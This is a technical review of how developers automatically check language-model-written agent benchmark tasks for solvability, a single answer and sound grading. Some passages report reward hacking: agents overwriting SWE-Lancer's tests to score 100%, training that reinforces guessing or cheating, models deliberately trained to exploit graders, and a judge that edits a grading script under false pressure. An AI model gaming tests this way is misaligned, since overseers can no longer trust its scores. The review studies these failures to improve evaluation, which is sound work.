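# Checking agent benchmark tasks written by language models for verifiability, solvability and a single answer

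## What a checker has to decide about a generated task

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a request, for example by running commands, opening files, searching the web or operating a website. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that a computer can mark, and train them on larger numbers of similar tasks. People used to write most of these tasks, but developers increasingly have language models write them too, because writing them takes a lot of expert labour and agents now improve so fast that a benchmark can soon stop distinguishing between them. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for data-analysis problems in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline for producing the software and command-line tasks on which the company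 trained its Beam model.

A language model that writes tasks will write some broken ones. The question may have two right answers, the agent may be unable to access a data file, or the marking script may reject good work. People also write broken tasks, and audits have found many in well-known benchmarks. Reading thousands of generated tasks by hand is slow, so developers add an automated checker, often another language model with some scripts around it, that reads or runs each task and decides whether to keep it. Broken tasks that the checker misses are hard to spot afterwards because agents often fail them just as they fail hard tasks.

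### The parts of a task

An agent task has four parts. The instruction describes what the agent should do. The environment is the files, tools, accounts and websites the agent works with. The reference answer is what the task's author considers correct, or the reference end state if the task is to change something. The grader, which can be a script, a matching rule or another model, marks the agent's result as right or wrong. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the instruction is to find the structural class of the crystal CsPbBr₃, the environment contains a table of ionic radii and a table of classification rules, and the reference answer is "distorted perovskite". Coding tasks usually have a working patch instead of a reference answer and a set of tests as the grader.

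A solver is an agent that attempts a task without seeing the reference answer. One complete attempt is a rollout, though Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it a trial.

A grader evaluates only the answer to a task, while a checker evaluates the task itself, including its grader. Published work confuses the two by calling both verifiers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use the word for graders, but the "task verifier" in *SKT* (2026), a paper on generating tasks that train agents to use supplied skill files, is a checker. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, gives an example of the difference. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader looks only at the waypoints, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. The grader would be running as coded, so the fault is in the task, and a checker should catch it.

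### Three properties

Call the instruction I and the environment E. Let A be the set of answers that satisfy I given everything in E, including anything in E that the solver has no permission to open. Count two answers as equivalent if they differ only in notation, as "1/2" and "0.5" do. Then:

- The task is *solvable* if a solver, using only the access the task grants, can work out at least one member of A.
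- It has a *unique answer* if A has exactly one member up to equivalence.
- It is *verifiable* if some cheap and repeatable procedure decides, for any proposed answer x, whether x belongs to A.

The grader is the author's attempt at that procedure. It is too loose if it passes an x outside A, and too strict if it fails an x inside A. Verifiability means only that a good grader could exist, so the checker still has to find out whether the supplied one is good and whether the reference answer is in A. A grader can be wrong even when the answer is as easy to verify as a duration. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, describes a task in the website benchmark WebArena that asked for the duration of a route. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the grader passed "45 + 8 minutes".

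Other papers have formalised parts of this. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) treats a simple research question as a list of constraints, each with a set of candidates that satisfy it. The answer is whatever appears in every set. In the paper's worked example, three constraints leave only Alan Turing, and without one of them, other people may also fit. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a problem underspecified if the unknowns can be filled in, consistently with the stated facts and rules, in ways that give different values for the quantity in question.

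On that second approach, missing information and multiple answers are the same defect. The definitions above partly separate them by letting E contain things that the solver cannot reach. But if E lacks the needed fact, every value the fact might have yields a member of A, so the task counts as lacking a unique answer even though most people would call it unsolvable. Two checkers can therefore agree on what is wrong with such a task and still label it differently.

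The properties also differ in what it takes to prove them. One successful rollout can prove that a task is solvable, but no number of failures can prove that it is impossible. *HERA* (2026) gives a separate solver a fresh copy of the environment, the public instruction and the public tools, and the solver's recorded run serves as the proof. Reflection AI acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't show a task to be impossible, but still discards tasks that a strong model fails to solve in a fixed number of attempts. *SearchArt* (2026), which generates search questions, lists possible reasons why no attempt succeeds: the question is too hard for that agent, the reference answer is wrong, the evidence is insufficient, the wording is ambiguous, or several answers fit.

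Uniqueness, unlike solvability, is easier to disprove than to prove. One other answer that fits the instruction disproves it, but no finite search can prove that an open-ended question has only one answer. Similarly, one wrong answer that passes shows that a grader is too loose, but a hundred wrong answers that fail don't show that the grader would reject the next one. So a checker can certify that a task is solvable, but for uniqueness and grading it can usually report only that it looked for a counterexample and did not find one. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly it searched.

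### One task, broken three ways

In an invented task, the file orders.csv lists one year's orders, and the March rows are North 120, North 80, South 190 and East 90. The instruction names the three regions and asks which had the highest total order value in March. The reference answer is North, with 200, and the grader compares names and ignores capitalization. This task is verifiable and solvable, and it has a single answer.

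If the question is reworded as "Which region did best in March?", North still has the highest total value, but South has the highest average order, at 190 against North's 100. The answer set A now contains both names. The task is still solvable, because a solver can compute either answer in a line of code, and still verifiable, because a grader that stored both could test membership instantly, but it no longer has a single answer. The original grader stores only North, so it fails any solver that used averages.

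If the task keeps its first wording but the file can be read only from an administrator account, which the solver does not have, there is still exactly one right answer and the grader can test it easily, but the solver cannot work it out. A reference script running as administrator prints North every time. Reflection AI requires its reference scripts to earn full marks in five runs out of five, but warns that such scripts can hide problems in the agent's environment, which is one reason it also runs live agents. Live agents would not settle whether this task is solvable either, because a solver that picks one of the three regions at random passes at least once in four attempts with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, about 80%. A successful rollout shows that the task is solvable only if the solver derived the answer, and someone or something has to read the transcript to check that.

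It is harder to write a task that fails only on verifiability, because most short answers are easy to test against a stored reference. Suppose a task asks for a database query that returns the region with the highest March total for *any* table with the same columns as orders.csv, with ties going to the alphabetically first name. All correct queries compute the same function, so the task has one answer up to equivalence, and a competent solver can write it. But no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary queries agree on every possible table. A grader that runs the submission only on orders.csv will pass a query that always prints "North", the correct answer for that file. A dozen well-chosen tables would catch nearly every wrong query that an agent is likely to submit, so verifiability is a matter of degree, and the checker has to judge whether the supplied tests are enough.

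A task can lack one of the three properties and have the others, so a checker that gives one verdict for all of them is hard to learn from. The judge in Kim and colleagues' system rates "verifiability", meaning that the question and data support a well-defined, gradable answer. This single rating covers all three properties, so when it is wrong, it doesn't show which one the judge missed. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), on generating computer-use tasks, requires tasks to pass separate checks for solvability, difficulty and grader reliability. It argues that rollouts and judges' verdicts do not by themselves establish that a task is valid.

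### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Benchmark builders had terms for what a checker has to decide before machine-written tasks became common. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 benchmarks, mostly built from human-written material, that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. The checklist has 43 items by ddkang's count, grouped under task validity, outcome validity and the quality of reporting. Builders still use it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, assesses its own benchmark under all three headings.

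Task validity means that a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the capability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the agent passes the evaluation if and only if it has solved the task. The task-validity items include whether tool versions are explicit, whether leftover data is cleared between runs, whether the agent cannot access the reference answers, and whether an automatic reference solver can do every task. The outcome-validity items depend on the kind of answer. Text matching, for instance, should accept equivalent expressions and reject a response that lists every possible answer, and a comparison of end states should accept every state that a successful agent could produce.

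Solvability corresponds to the "if" half of task validity, and verifiability belongs under outcome validity. No single item covers the requirement for a unique answer. The end-state check just mentioned covers part of it, as do the item on correct reference answers and, in Zhu and colleagues' own assessments, the solvability item. They don't give the solvability point to WebArena or to BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, because nobody had fully checked those tasks for ambiguity.

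The checklist also covers shortcuts, which the three properties leave out. If the folder that holds orders.csv also holds a file containing the word "North", the task is still solvable and has one answer that is easy to test, but it no longer measures any ability to analyse data. A checker that looks only for the three properties will approve such a task, even though it fails the "only if" half of task validity. Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that a benchmark with such a shortcut isn't valid just because no agent has used it so far, since the next one may.

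*Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, offers a checklist that separates task validity from outcome validity, but the paper and its project website classify the same flaw in τ-bench differently. τ-bench simulates customer service, and 38% of its airline tasks are requests that the agent ought to refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. The paper's introduction presents this as a failure of task validity, but the score table on the website gives τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. Seven of the ten benchmarks in the table fall short on task validity, and τ-bench, the paper's leading example, is not one of them. Either classification is defensible, because one can blame the task for being trivial to pass or the grader for not checking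 whether the agent understood the rules.

### False approvals and false alarms

A checker makes a false approval when it passes a flawed task and raises a false alarm when it flags a sound one. Its recall is the share of real defects that it finds. Its precision is the share of its reported defects that are real. Here is how these play out for 1,000 generated tasks, if 30% are flawed and the checker catches half of those while rejecting 10% of the sound ones (invented rates, with one defect per flawed task):

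| | Checker passes | Checker flags | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed tasks | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Sound tasks | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 accepted tasks, 150 (19%) are flawed. The developer has discarded more than a fifth of the tasks to reduce the share that are flawed from 30% to 19%. The checker's recall is 50% and its precision is 68% (150/220). "False approval rate" could mean the 50% of flawed tasks that the checker accepted or the 19% of accepted tasks that are flawed, so any such figure needs a stated denominator.

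In general, with a flawed share f, recall r and false-alarm rate a, the flawed share after checking is

f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)(1 − a)].

Equivalently, the checker multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound tasks by (1 − r)/(1 − a), here 0.5/0.9, whatever that ratio was. The quality of the accepted set therefore depends heavily on the generator. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 8 of 144 sampled machine-written tasks were invalid, mostly because of ambiguous descriptions, incomplete information or functions that the environment lacked. The imaginary checker would accept 4 of these flawed tasks and about 122 of the sound ones. About 97% of the accepted set would then be valid, but that figure may be very little evidence of how well the checker works, because most of the tasks were valid before checking. The checker's precision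 would drop to about 23%, so more than three in four of the tasks it rejected would be sound.

Filtering for difficulty reduces the benefit of checking. Benchmark builders usually discard tasks that solvers find easy, which removes some sound tasks but keeps the unsolvable ones. If solvers failed all 150 flawed tasks among the 780 accepted, and half of the sound ones were too easy, the final set would have 150 flawed tasks out of 465, or 32%, slightly worse than before any checking.

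### What flawed tasks do to scores and training

Unsolvable tasks make an agent's score too low, and graders that accept wrong answers make it too high. If the 19% of flawed tasks in the example are all unsolvable, a perfect agent scores 81%. If their graders all accept anything, an agent that can't solve any task scores 19%.

Zhu and colleagues found errors of this size, some lowering scores and others raising them, again on benchmarks built largely by people. In the browser section of the original OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 problems, which lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. On KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics processors, the tests varied the numbers in the inputs but never their shapes or memory layouts, which inflated the share of programs counted as correct by 31 percentage points. On the τ-bench airline tasks,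 the do-nothing agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Faulty tasks do a different kind of damage in reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts each task several times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. The common method GRPO scores each rollout against the average of its group, so a group whose rollouts all get the same reward provides no training signal, as Gupta and Joshi explain in their review of 58 studies of grader errors. An unsolvable task with a strict grader therefore mostly wastes computing time. It does harm when a rollout passes anyway, because that rollout must have guessed or cheated, and training can then reinforce only that behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses this effect to produce models that exploit graders, by training them on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests.

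A loose grader rewards wrong answers, but it is less clear how much harm this does. Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is that the rate of such errors matters less than whether the model can find one and repeat it. In one controlled arithmetic experiment that they cite, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader wrongly rewarded responses with the trigger "python". Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm from a flaw that nobody had planted. Zhang trained the same small models twice on human-written beginner programming tasks, once with the roughly three tests that came with each task and once with about a hundred different ones. In the main model family, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. On held-out tasks, however, the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart.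 The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so a larger model trained for longer might still learn to exploit the weak tests. Neither experiment used agent tasks, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of agentic grading.

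## Reports from pipelines that check their own tasks

Most published evidence on automated task checking comes from the people who built the pipelines. They describe their checks, count the tasks that passed, and show that those tasks are hard for current agents or useful for training them. This evidence is weaker because the same system usually both wrote and checked the tasks. The tasks in this section are machine-written unless otherwise noted.

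### How AutoSciBench builds a task

AutoSciBench, Kim and colleagues' system for data-analysis problems, works from two plans, a *concept* and a *recipe*. The concept specifies a scientific domain, a type of data and the operations to test. The recipe specifies whether to reuse, download or simulate the data, how to put the correct answer into the data, how to compute and double-check that answer, and how to word the question without giving away the method. The first concepts come from three human-written benchmarks (CompBioBench for computational biology, MatTools for materials science and MedCTA for clinical imaging) and from analysis workflows in recent scientific papers.

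An agent then carries out the recipe. It makes the files, runs code to compute the reference answer, and writes a question whose answer a grader can match character by character. Three solvers attempt the task without seeing the reference answer. A judge reads the question, the files, the reference answer and all three transcripts, then decides whether the task is verifiable, which here also means that it is solvable and has a unique answer. The judge also rates the task as easy if all three attempts succeeded, hard if none did, and moderate otherwise.

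The agent stops once it has built a task that is both verifiable and hard. Otherwise it revises the recipe and builds the task again. After four recipe revisions in a row without success, it changes the concept. A run lasts at most ten rounds. The system then keeps one task from each run, with a preference for harder versions, so a run that never reached the goal can still supply a task.

Kim and colleagues did all this twice, once with Claude Opus 4.8 in every role and once with GPT-5.6 Sol in every role. Each model made 50 tasks per field. The average cost per task was $22 to $58 with Opus 4.8, depending on the field, and $110 to $114 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

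In one of their examples, the first version of a task asked how many original molecules a set of sequencing reads came from, and a solver could answer by counting the distinct molecular tags in the data. The revised version added copying errors to the tags, so some distinct sequences were damaged copies of the same tag. All three solvers counted every distinct sequence and got the wrong answer. Real sequencing data contain such errors, so this looks like a fair way to make the task harder. But three failed attempts could also mean that the reference answer is wrong.

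### What three failures mean

Failed attempts are just as hard to interpret on human-written benchmarks, where either the agent or the task may be at fault. The best models at first scored only about 17% on *BixBench*, a set of computational-biology questions. According to *Speak to a Protein*, a paper on an AI assistant for protein analysis, that score reflected both the agents' limits and a lot of noise in the benchmark. Experts later made a 50-task version by removing or rewriting ambiguous questions and correcting wrong reference answers.

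Some arithmetic shows how much this matters to a pipeline that looks for hard tasks. Suppose that a share b of the drafts are broken and that solvers never pass those. Suppose also that solvers pass a sound task with probability p on each independent attempt. Among the tasks with no success in k attempts, the broken share is

b / [b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^k].

A task that nobody solves is more likely to be broken if the solvers are better or make more attempts. If 10% of drafts are broken and each gets three attempts, about 24% of the unsolved tasks are broken when solvers pass sound tasks 30% of the time, and about 80% are broken when they pass them 70% of the time. With a 30% pass rate, raising the number of attempts to ten also brings the share to about 80%.

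The formula treats all sound tasks as equally hard, so it overestimates the share of unsolved tasks that are broken. At the other extreme, solvers with a 30% success rate would always pass 30% of the sound tasks and never pass the rest. About 14% of the unsolved tasks would then be broken, however many attempts the solvers made. Real sets of tasks fall between these extremes.

The judge has to undo this concentration of broken tasks. Three failures multiply the ratio of broken to sound tasks by 1/(1 − p)³, which is about 3 when p is 30% and about 37 when p is 70%. The imaginary checker from the previous section, which catches half of the broken tasks and rejects 10% of the sound ones, would reduce the share of broken tasks only from 80% to about 70%. To get back to the original 10% with the same false-alarm rate, it would have to catch about 98% of the broken tasks.

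Repeating the process until a task passes makes the problem worse. In the 70% case with that checker, about 7% of drafts per round would be labelled "verifiable and hard" (5% broken and 2% sound). Over ten rounds, 53% of runs would end with an accepted task, and 37% of all runs would end with a broken one, even though only one draft in ten was broken. These figures assume that each round's draft is independent of the others. In AutoSciBench, revisions make tasks harder from round to round, which lowers p and lets more sound tasks through, so the real figures should be better.

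A grader that is too strict also makes a task look hard. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that model-written graders tend to err by being too strict.

### The judge's instructions

Selecting for difficulty therefore depends heavily on the judge's verdict, and Kim and colleagues published the judge's prompt. The judge must first work out what the question asks for, and then whether the question and files imply one most accurate way of answering it. Disagreement among solvers counts against the task only when the competing methods are "equally target-faithful" and lead to different answers. If a solver used a default method, took a shortcut or skipped a correction, the judge should treat the wrong answer as the solver's failure.

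Some rule like this is necessary because weak solvers disagree about every hard problem, and a judge that took disagreement as proof of ambiguity would reject the tasks that the pipeline exists to find. But the rule also favors accepting a task when the judge is unsure. The judge sees the reference answer and the recipe. The prompt lets it use the recipe only to clarify what the question means, not as proof that a solver could have found the answer. A person would find it hard to separate these two uses, and a model may too. The procedure also doesn't require the judge to compute the answer itself and compare it with the reference, so a task with a wrong reference answer could pass.

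One of the published tasks shows how much can depend on the rule. It gives a table of how much nitrogen a porous solid takes up at different pressures and asks for the surface area by "the standard multi-point BET method", which fits a straight line to part of the table. Chemists conventionally fit the range from about 5% to 30% of the saturation pressure. The generator simulated the data and deliberately distorted them outside the region it used for fitting. The published rows at 5%, 6% and 7.5% do not lie on one line, so the conventional range is unlikely to give the reference answer of 275.0. The uptake also falls as the pressure rises from 6% to 7.5%, which should not happen in a real solid at equilibrium. One chemist might say that a careful analyst would find the undistorted part of the data, and another that "standard" means the conventional range. A judge following the prompt will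 probably accept the reference answer, because it can classify the conventional range as a default method.

### What a success shows

A successful attempt is better evidence that a task is solvable when the answer is hard to guess. One AutoSciBench task requires a stress value to twelve decimal places. No solver will guess that value, so a single match almost certainly means that the reference answer can be derived from the files. Another task requires choosing which of four categories describes a cancer patient's response to treatment, so a solver can succeed by guessing, as in the three-region example in the previous section.

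Some pipelines check tasks with a program instead of a live solver. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes a validation program along with each task. The program simulates the requested process on a synthetic copy of a website and produces the grading conditions. This shows that the copied site supports what the task asks. It is weaker evidence that an agent can complete the task through the web pages, since the program uses a code interface to the site.

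*SKT* combines a program with live attempts. Its skill files are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each task goes through these checks in order:

- A rule-based check confirms that the package is complete and runs the reference solution in a clean workspace, where it must earn full marks. It also looks for reference values copied word for word into material that the solver can see.
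- A model then reviews whether the instruction clearly names the required output, whether the environment holds all the necessary information, and whether anything visible gives away the answer in other words.
- Two rollouts follow under identical conditions, except that only one has the skill files. The one with the files must score higher.
- Finally a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, attempts the task five times with the skill files. Three or more perfect scores mean that the task is too easy.

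A task that fails any check goes back for repair and starts again from the rule-based check. *SkillGenBench* (2026) uses a similar paired test, in which the solver attempts the task once with the source document and once without it. The attempt without the document estimates how much of the answer comes from the model's prior knowledge.

The paired test in *SKT* is sensible, but one pair of rollouts is a small sample. If the skill files made no difference and the solver passed half the time either way, the rollout with the files would still score higher in one pair out of four. That rollout doesn't have to succeed completely either, because graders can award partial credit and it only has to score higher than the other. The difficulty check sets a maximum pass rate for the smaller model but no minimum, so a task that the model fails five times out of five can be accepted. When a task is accepted,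 the main evidence that it can be solved is the author's own reference solution, which may rely on things the instruction never mentions.

Better evidence came later in the same project, when four stronger models attempted each of the 4,000 accepted tasks in two different agent programs. Of the 32,000 combinations of task, model and program, 27,164 produced a rollout that earned full marks and used the skill files properly. A task that no model solved in either program would account for eight of the remaining 4,836, so there can be at most 604 such tasks. At least 3,396 of the accepted tasks, about 85%, therefore have a recorded solution. These solutions show that agents could satisfy the graders, but not that the graders were right.

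*Agent World Model in the Wild* describes WildAWM, a pipeline that generates long computer-use tasks involving websites, local files and other services. The pipeline accepts a task only if at least one of six rollouts succeeds. The rollouts are drawn from 18 combinations of three models and six agent programs. Three of the rollouts get a hint, and a success with a hint is enough. In the paper's worked example, an order for surge protectors, one of the three hinted rollouts succeeded and none of the unhinted ones did.

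Success with a hint shows that a path to the goal exists, but not that a solver could find it from the instruction. The pipeline writes hints from its private notes on the task, so a hint may supply the very fact that the instruction left out. A follow-up test largely resolves this concern. It gave each task (apparently the 33 held out for evaluation) to 24 combinations of model and agent program, seemingly without hints, and each task was solved by at least one combination. GPT-6 Astra failed all eight of its attempts at 27.3% of the held-out tasks. If both tests used the same 33 tasks, one of the strongest models available failed nine solvable tasks, and a pipeline that discards whatever a strong model cannot solve, as Reflection AI's does, would have thrown them out.

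### Agreement between judges

Successful rollouts mean little if the grader is wrong, and WildAWM has the most elaborate check for grading errors. Three judges mark each of the six rollouts: the grading script that came with the task, a model that reads the evidence, and an agent that inspects the computer's files and databases before and after the attempt. WildAWM accepts a task only if all three judges agree on all six rollouts, the script fails an untouched environment, at least one rollout succeeds, the three rollouts without hints do not all succeed, and the agent judge keeps to its verdict under pressure.

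In the pressure test, a fresh agent judge first gives its own verdict. The pipeline then sends it a false message that an independent audit reached the opposite conclusion, and prompts it to investigate again. A judge that gives in and edits the grading script fails the test. This is a useful check on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever someone tells them, but a judge can pass it by sticking to a wrong verdict.

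Agreement between the three judges is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because they are not independent. The model judge reads values that the grading script extracted, so if the script reads from the wrong place, the model judge is likely to miss the same thing. The same model, GLM-5.2, writes the tasks, serves as both the model judge and the agent judge, and is one of the three solver models. In addition, when the judges disagree, the generator rewrites the script and the scoring rubric and tries again. Accepted tasks needed 1.09 such repairs on average. Many of those repairs presumably fixed real faults, but a pipeline that keeps revising until all the judges agree will also sometimes reach agreement on a mistake.

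*Agent World Model in the Wild* includes a partly independent test of its grading scripts, using two models that had no part in making the tasks. On 100 randomly sampled rollouts, the scripts gave the same verdict as GPT-5.6 Sol in 92% of cases, and the same was true for Claude Opus 5. The two models agreed with each other in only 89%, so the scripts did about as well as one could hope when other models are the standard. The models judged attempts at the tasks, but did not assess whether the tasks were clear or had more than one acceptable result.

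The WildAWM developers also tested their checks by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on data made with one check removed at a time. With all five checks, it averaged 31.86% on four sets of tasks, against 22.25% before training. Without the requirement that judges agree, it averaged 22.56%, losing nearly all of the gain. Much of the effect comes from WildAWM's own held-out tasks, which had passed the same checks. On the three outside benchmarks alone, the averages work out at 35.3% with all the checks, 28.8% without judge agreement, and 29.5% for the untrained model. Requiring judges to agree still seems to have helped, though results vary widely between benchmarks, and on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark, training on the fully checked data gave slightly worse results than no training.

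Removing the solvability check lowered the overall average the least, by 2.6 points. That makes sense if the small model learned only from successful rollouts, as in the project's main training runs, because unsolvable tasks don't produce any.

*SKT* reports a larger effect from checking as a whole. Training Qwen3.5-9B on unchecked data lowered its score on all four benchmarks, while training on checked data raised all four, and the two versions differed by 11.9 to 24.6 points. But neither the tasks nor the rollouts in the unchecked data were checked. A model that imitates failed rollouts will get worse however good the tasks are, so the comparison doesn't show how much the task checks contributed.

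### Ratings that disagree with the solvers

For a more direct measure of quality, Kim and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rate the finished tasks and the human-written ones from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on verifiability, usefulness and suitability for testing agents. The raters saw only the question and its attached files, not the reference answer or any transcripts. They could open the files but not run code or search the web. The table gives the average verifiability rating next to the accuracy of the best of ten solvers.

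| Field | Who wrote the tasks | Verifiability (1–5) | Best solver's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computational biology | People | 2.43 | 98.0% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 3.08 | 81.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.08 | 96.0% |
| Materials science | People | 4.76 | 97.7% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 3.49 | 90.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.93 | 96.0% |
| Clinical imaging | People | 2.38 | not comparable (free-text answers) |
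| | Opus 4.8 | 2.99 | 82.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.60 | 90.0% |

The machine-written tasks were rated higher than the human-written ones for verifiability in two fields, but clearly lower in materials science. The main result, that machine-written tasks get higher average ratings in all three fields, holds in materials science only because the human-written tasks there scored low for usefulness (1.49) and suitability (1.39).

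The rating of 2.43 in the first row, between "poor" and "acceptable", is oddly low. It is supposed to measure whether a question has a clear answer that someone can check, yet GPT-6 Astra gave the expected answer to 98% of these questions, and Opus 5 to 94%. If the questions were as ambiguous as the rating suggests, agents would not match the human authors' answers so often.

The raters' instructions probably explain this. Raters had to judge each question on its attached files alone and mark it down for missing inputs, but CompBioBench does not supply everything in its files. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* (Nair, Gunsalus and colleagues, 2026) describes starting agents in a nearly empty environment, where they must fetch data and tools themselves. A question that relies on a public database would look incomplete to a rater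 who cannot go online, but fine to a solver who can. The rating therefore probably measured largely whether a task was self-contained. AutoSciBench's writing instructions require every question to name its input files and exact answer format, which such a rater would reward. The raters had to give a short reason for each score, and their reasons for the human tasks would show whether this explanation is correct.

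The 98% may be somewhat too high. It comes from a public leaderboard, and its reasoning setting either differed from that of the other runs or was not reported. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* also warns that solutions posted online may interfere with agents' runs. But for the 2.43 to hold, leaks would have to explain a great many correct answers.

The two raters tended to rank tasks in the same order. Their rank correlation for verifiability was 0.74 across all the benchmarks, lower than for usefulness (0.84) or suitability (0.87), and it fell to 0.57 in materials science. Kim and colleagues take this agreement as support for the ratings. It shows that the raters were consistent, but both worked under the same restrictions and would have made the same mistake about CompBioBench. The correlation also covers only these ratings, not the yes-or-no verdicts that determined which tasks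 needed revision.

There is some sign that each model's ratings favoured its own tasks. Both models rated GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks as more verifiable than Opus 4.8's, but in computational biology the difference was 1.43 points in GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings and 0.55 in Opus 4.8's. The pattern was the same in the other two fields. Opus 4.8 gave its own computational-biology tasks an average of 3.47, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 2.71, which is below "acceptable".

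### Later models solve most of the tasks

The solver scores are better evidence about AutoSciBench than the ratings, and they are fairly reassuring. Averaged over the three fields, Opus 4.8 got 62.3% on the tasks it had written, and the newer Opus 5 got 81.8% on them. GPT-5.6 Sol got 78.9% on its own tasks, and GPT-6 Astra got 94.0% on them. So a better model would get right at least half of the attempts that Opus 4.8 failed, and about 70% of those that GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

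These scores also limit how many tasks can be impossible. If a solver averages 96%, at most 4% of the tasks can be impossible. So at most 4% to 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks are impossible, depending on the field, and at most 10% to 19% of Opus 4.8's. The true shares are probably lower, since even the best solver fails some sound tasks. These limits rule out the worst cases in the arithmetic above, where most of the hard tasks were broken.

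Part of the tasks' original difficulty may have been due to chance. In a comparison of ways to generate materials-science tasks, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 35.0% of its attempts on tasks from the full method. On the finished benchmark in the same field, it succeeded in 62.0%. The two figures may not cover the same tasks, but a rise like this would be expected because a solver that passes a task half the time will fail three attempts in a row one time in eight, and the pipeline is more likely to keep tasks where that happened.

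High scores are good evidence that most of the tasks are solvable, but weaker evidence that each has only one right answer, because a solver can match the reference answer to a flawed task. If a question has two defensible answers, a newer model may happen to give the same one as the model that wrote the task. It may also repeat that model's mistake, which is more likely when both models come from the same company.

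### One model in three roles

When the same model writes, solves and judges AutoSciBench tasks, a task counts as hard only if the model's answers with and without the recipe conflict. The model computes one answer using the recipe, then fails to reach that answer in three attempts without it. The same model then decides which answer was right, again with access to the recipe.

This arrangement handles the model's false beliefs about the science better than might be expected. The solvers will tend to share a false belief and match the wrong reference answer, so the task counts as easy and goes back for revision. Mistakes that happen only during construction, such as a bug in the simulation code or an assumption left out of the question, are more dangerous. Solvers fail those tasks, which makes them look hard, and only the judge's reading of the transcripts can keep them out of the benchmark.

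The other pipelines divide the work a little more. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote, repaired and reviewed the tasks in *SKT*, but another model tested the difficulty and three others joined it in the later attempts. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides the work further. In its cybersecurity tasks, the solver must recover a secret string called a flag. Eight models wrote the tasks. Scripts checked that each environment and its scoring worked, and a filter removed tasks on which one designated model got full marks. Several agents then inspected the trial runs for unsolvable tasks and shortcuts, and people made the final decision. Guo and colleagues kept 66 of 169 candidates, but that is not a pass rate, because they wanted exactly one task per category from each author model in each round. In the first round, the best solver found the flag at least once in three attempts on 81% of the 48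 tasks. Flags are practically impossible to guess, so at least 39 of those tasks have a solution.

Human review of every task takes the time that automated checking was meant to save, but without it, a pipeline's own records cannot give a false approval rate. WildAWM accepted 53% of its candidates, a figure that could result from checks that caught every flaw or from checks that rejected tasks at random. Repeating the check with the same model doesn't help much, because the model tends to overlook the same flaws again. Finding out how many accepted tasks are flawed requires another way to identify flaws, such as having an expert work through a sample from scratch or planting known defects and counting how many the checker finds.

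## Tests for a single answer in search questions

Successful rollouts are weak evidence that a task has only one right answer. This matters most for search questions, which give an agent a few vague clues and ask it to identify one person, film or record on the open web. Developers generate these questions by the tens of thousands. Unless noted, language models wrote the questions in this section.

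### How developers make search questions hard

Many pipelines imitate BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that people wrote by starting from an answer and working backwards. An automated pipeline likewise starts by picking a little-known target, then collects facts about it and turns them into clues. It then makes any names and exact dates in the clues vaguer, because an agent could paste them into a search engine.

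*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the structure with a question about films. The question asks for the release year of a film featuring the actor who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, the actor who played Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour*, and the actor who played Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job*. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Each pair has made several films together, but only *The Dark Knight Rises* has all three, so the answer is 2012. The real pipeline uses three or four such clues and collects further facts around each. It blurs them in two stages, first replacing the outermost names with broader descriptions and then loosening other details, for example by turning a date into a range.

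*FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways to blur a value. For example, "1863" can become "the second half of the nineteenth century", "Hannah" can become a person whose given name is a palindrome, and Canada can become a North American country that does not border Mexico. The last description fits only Canada if North America means Canada, the United States and Mexico, but it fits 19 countries if Central America and the Caribbean are included. For Chinese medical questions, *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces medical terms with symptoms or descriptions of the disease process. This seems especially risky because many diseases share symptoms.

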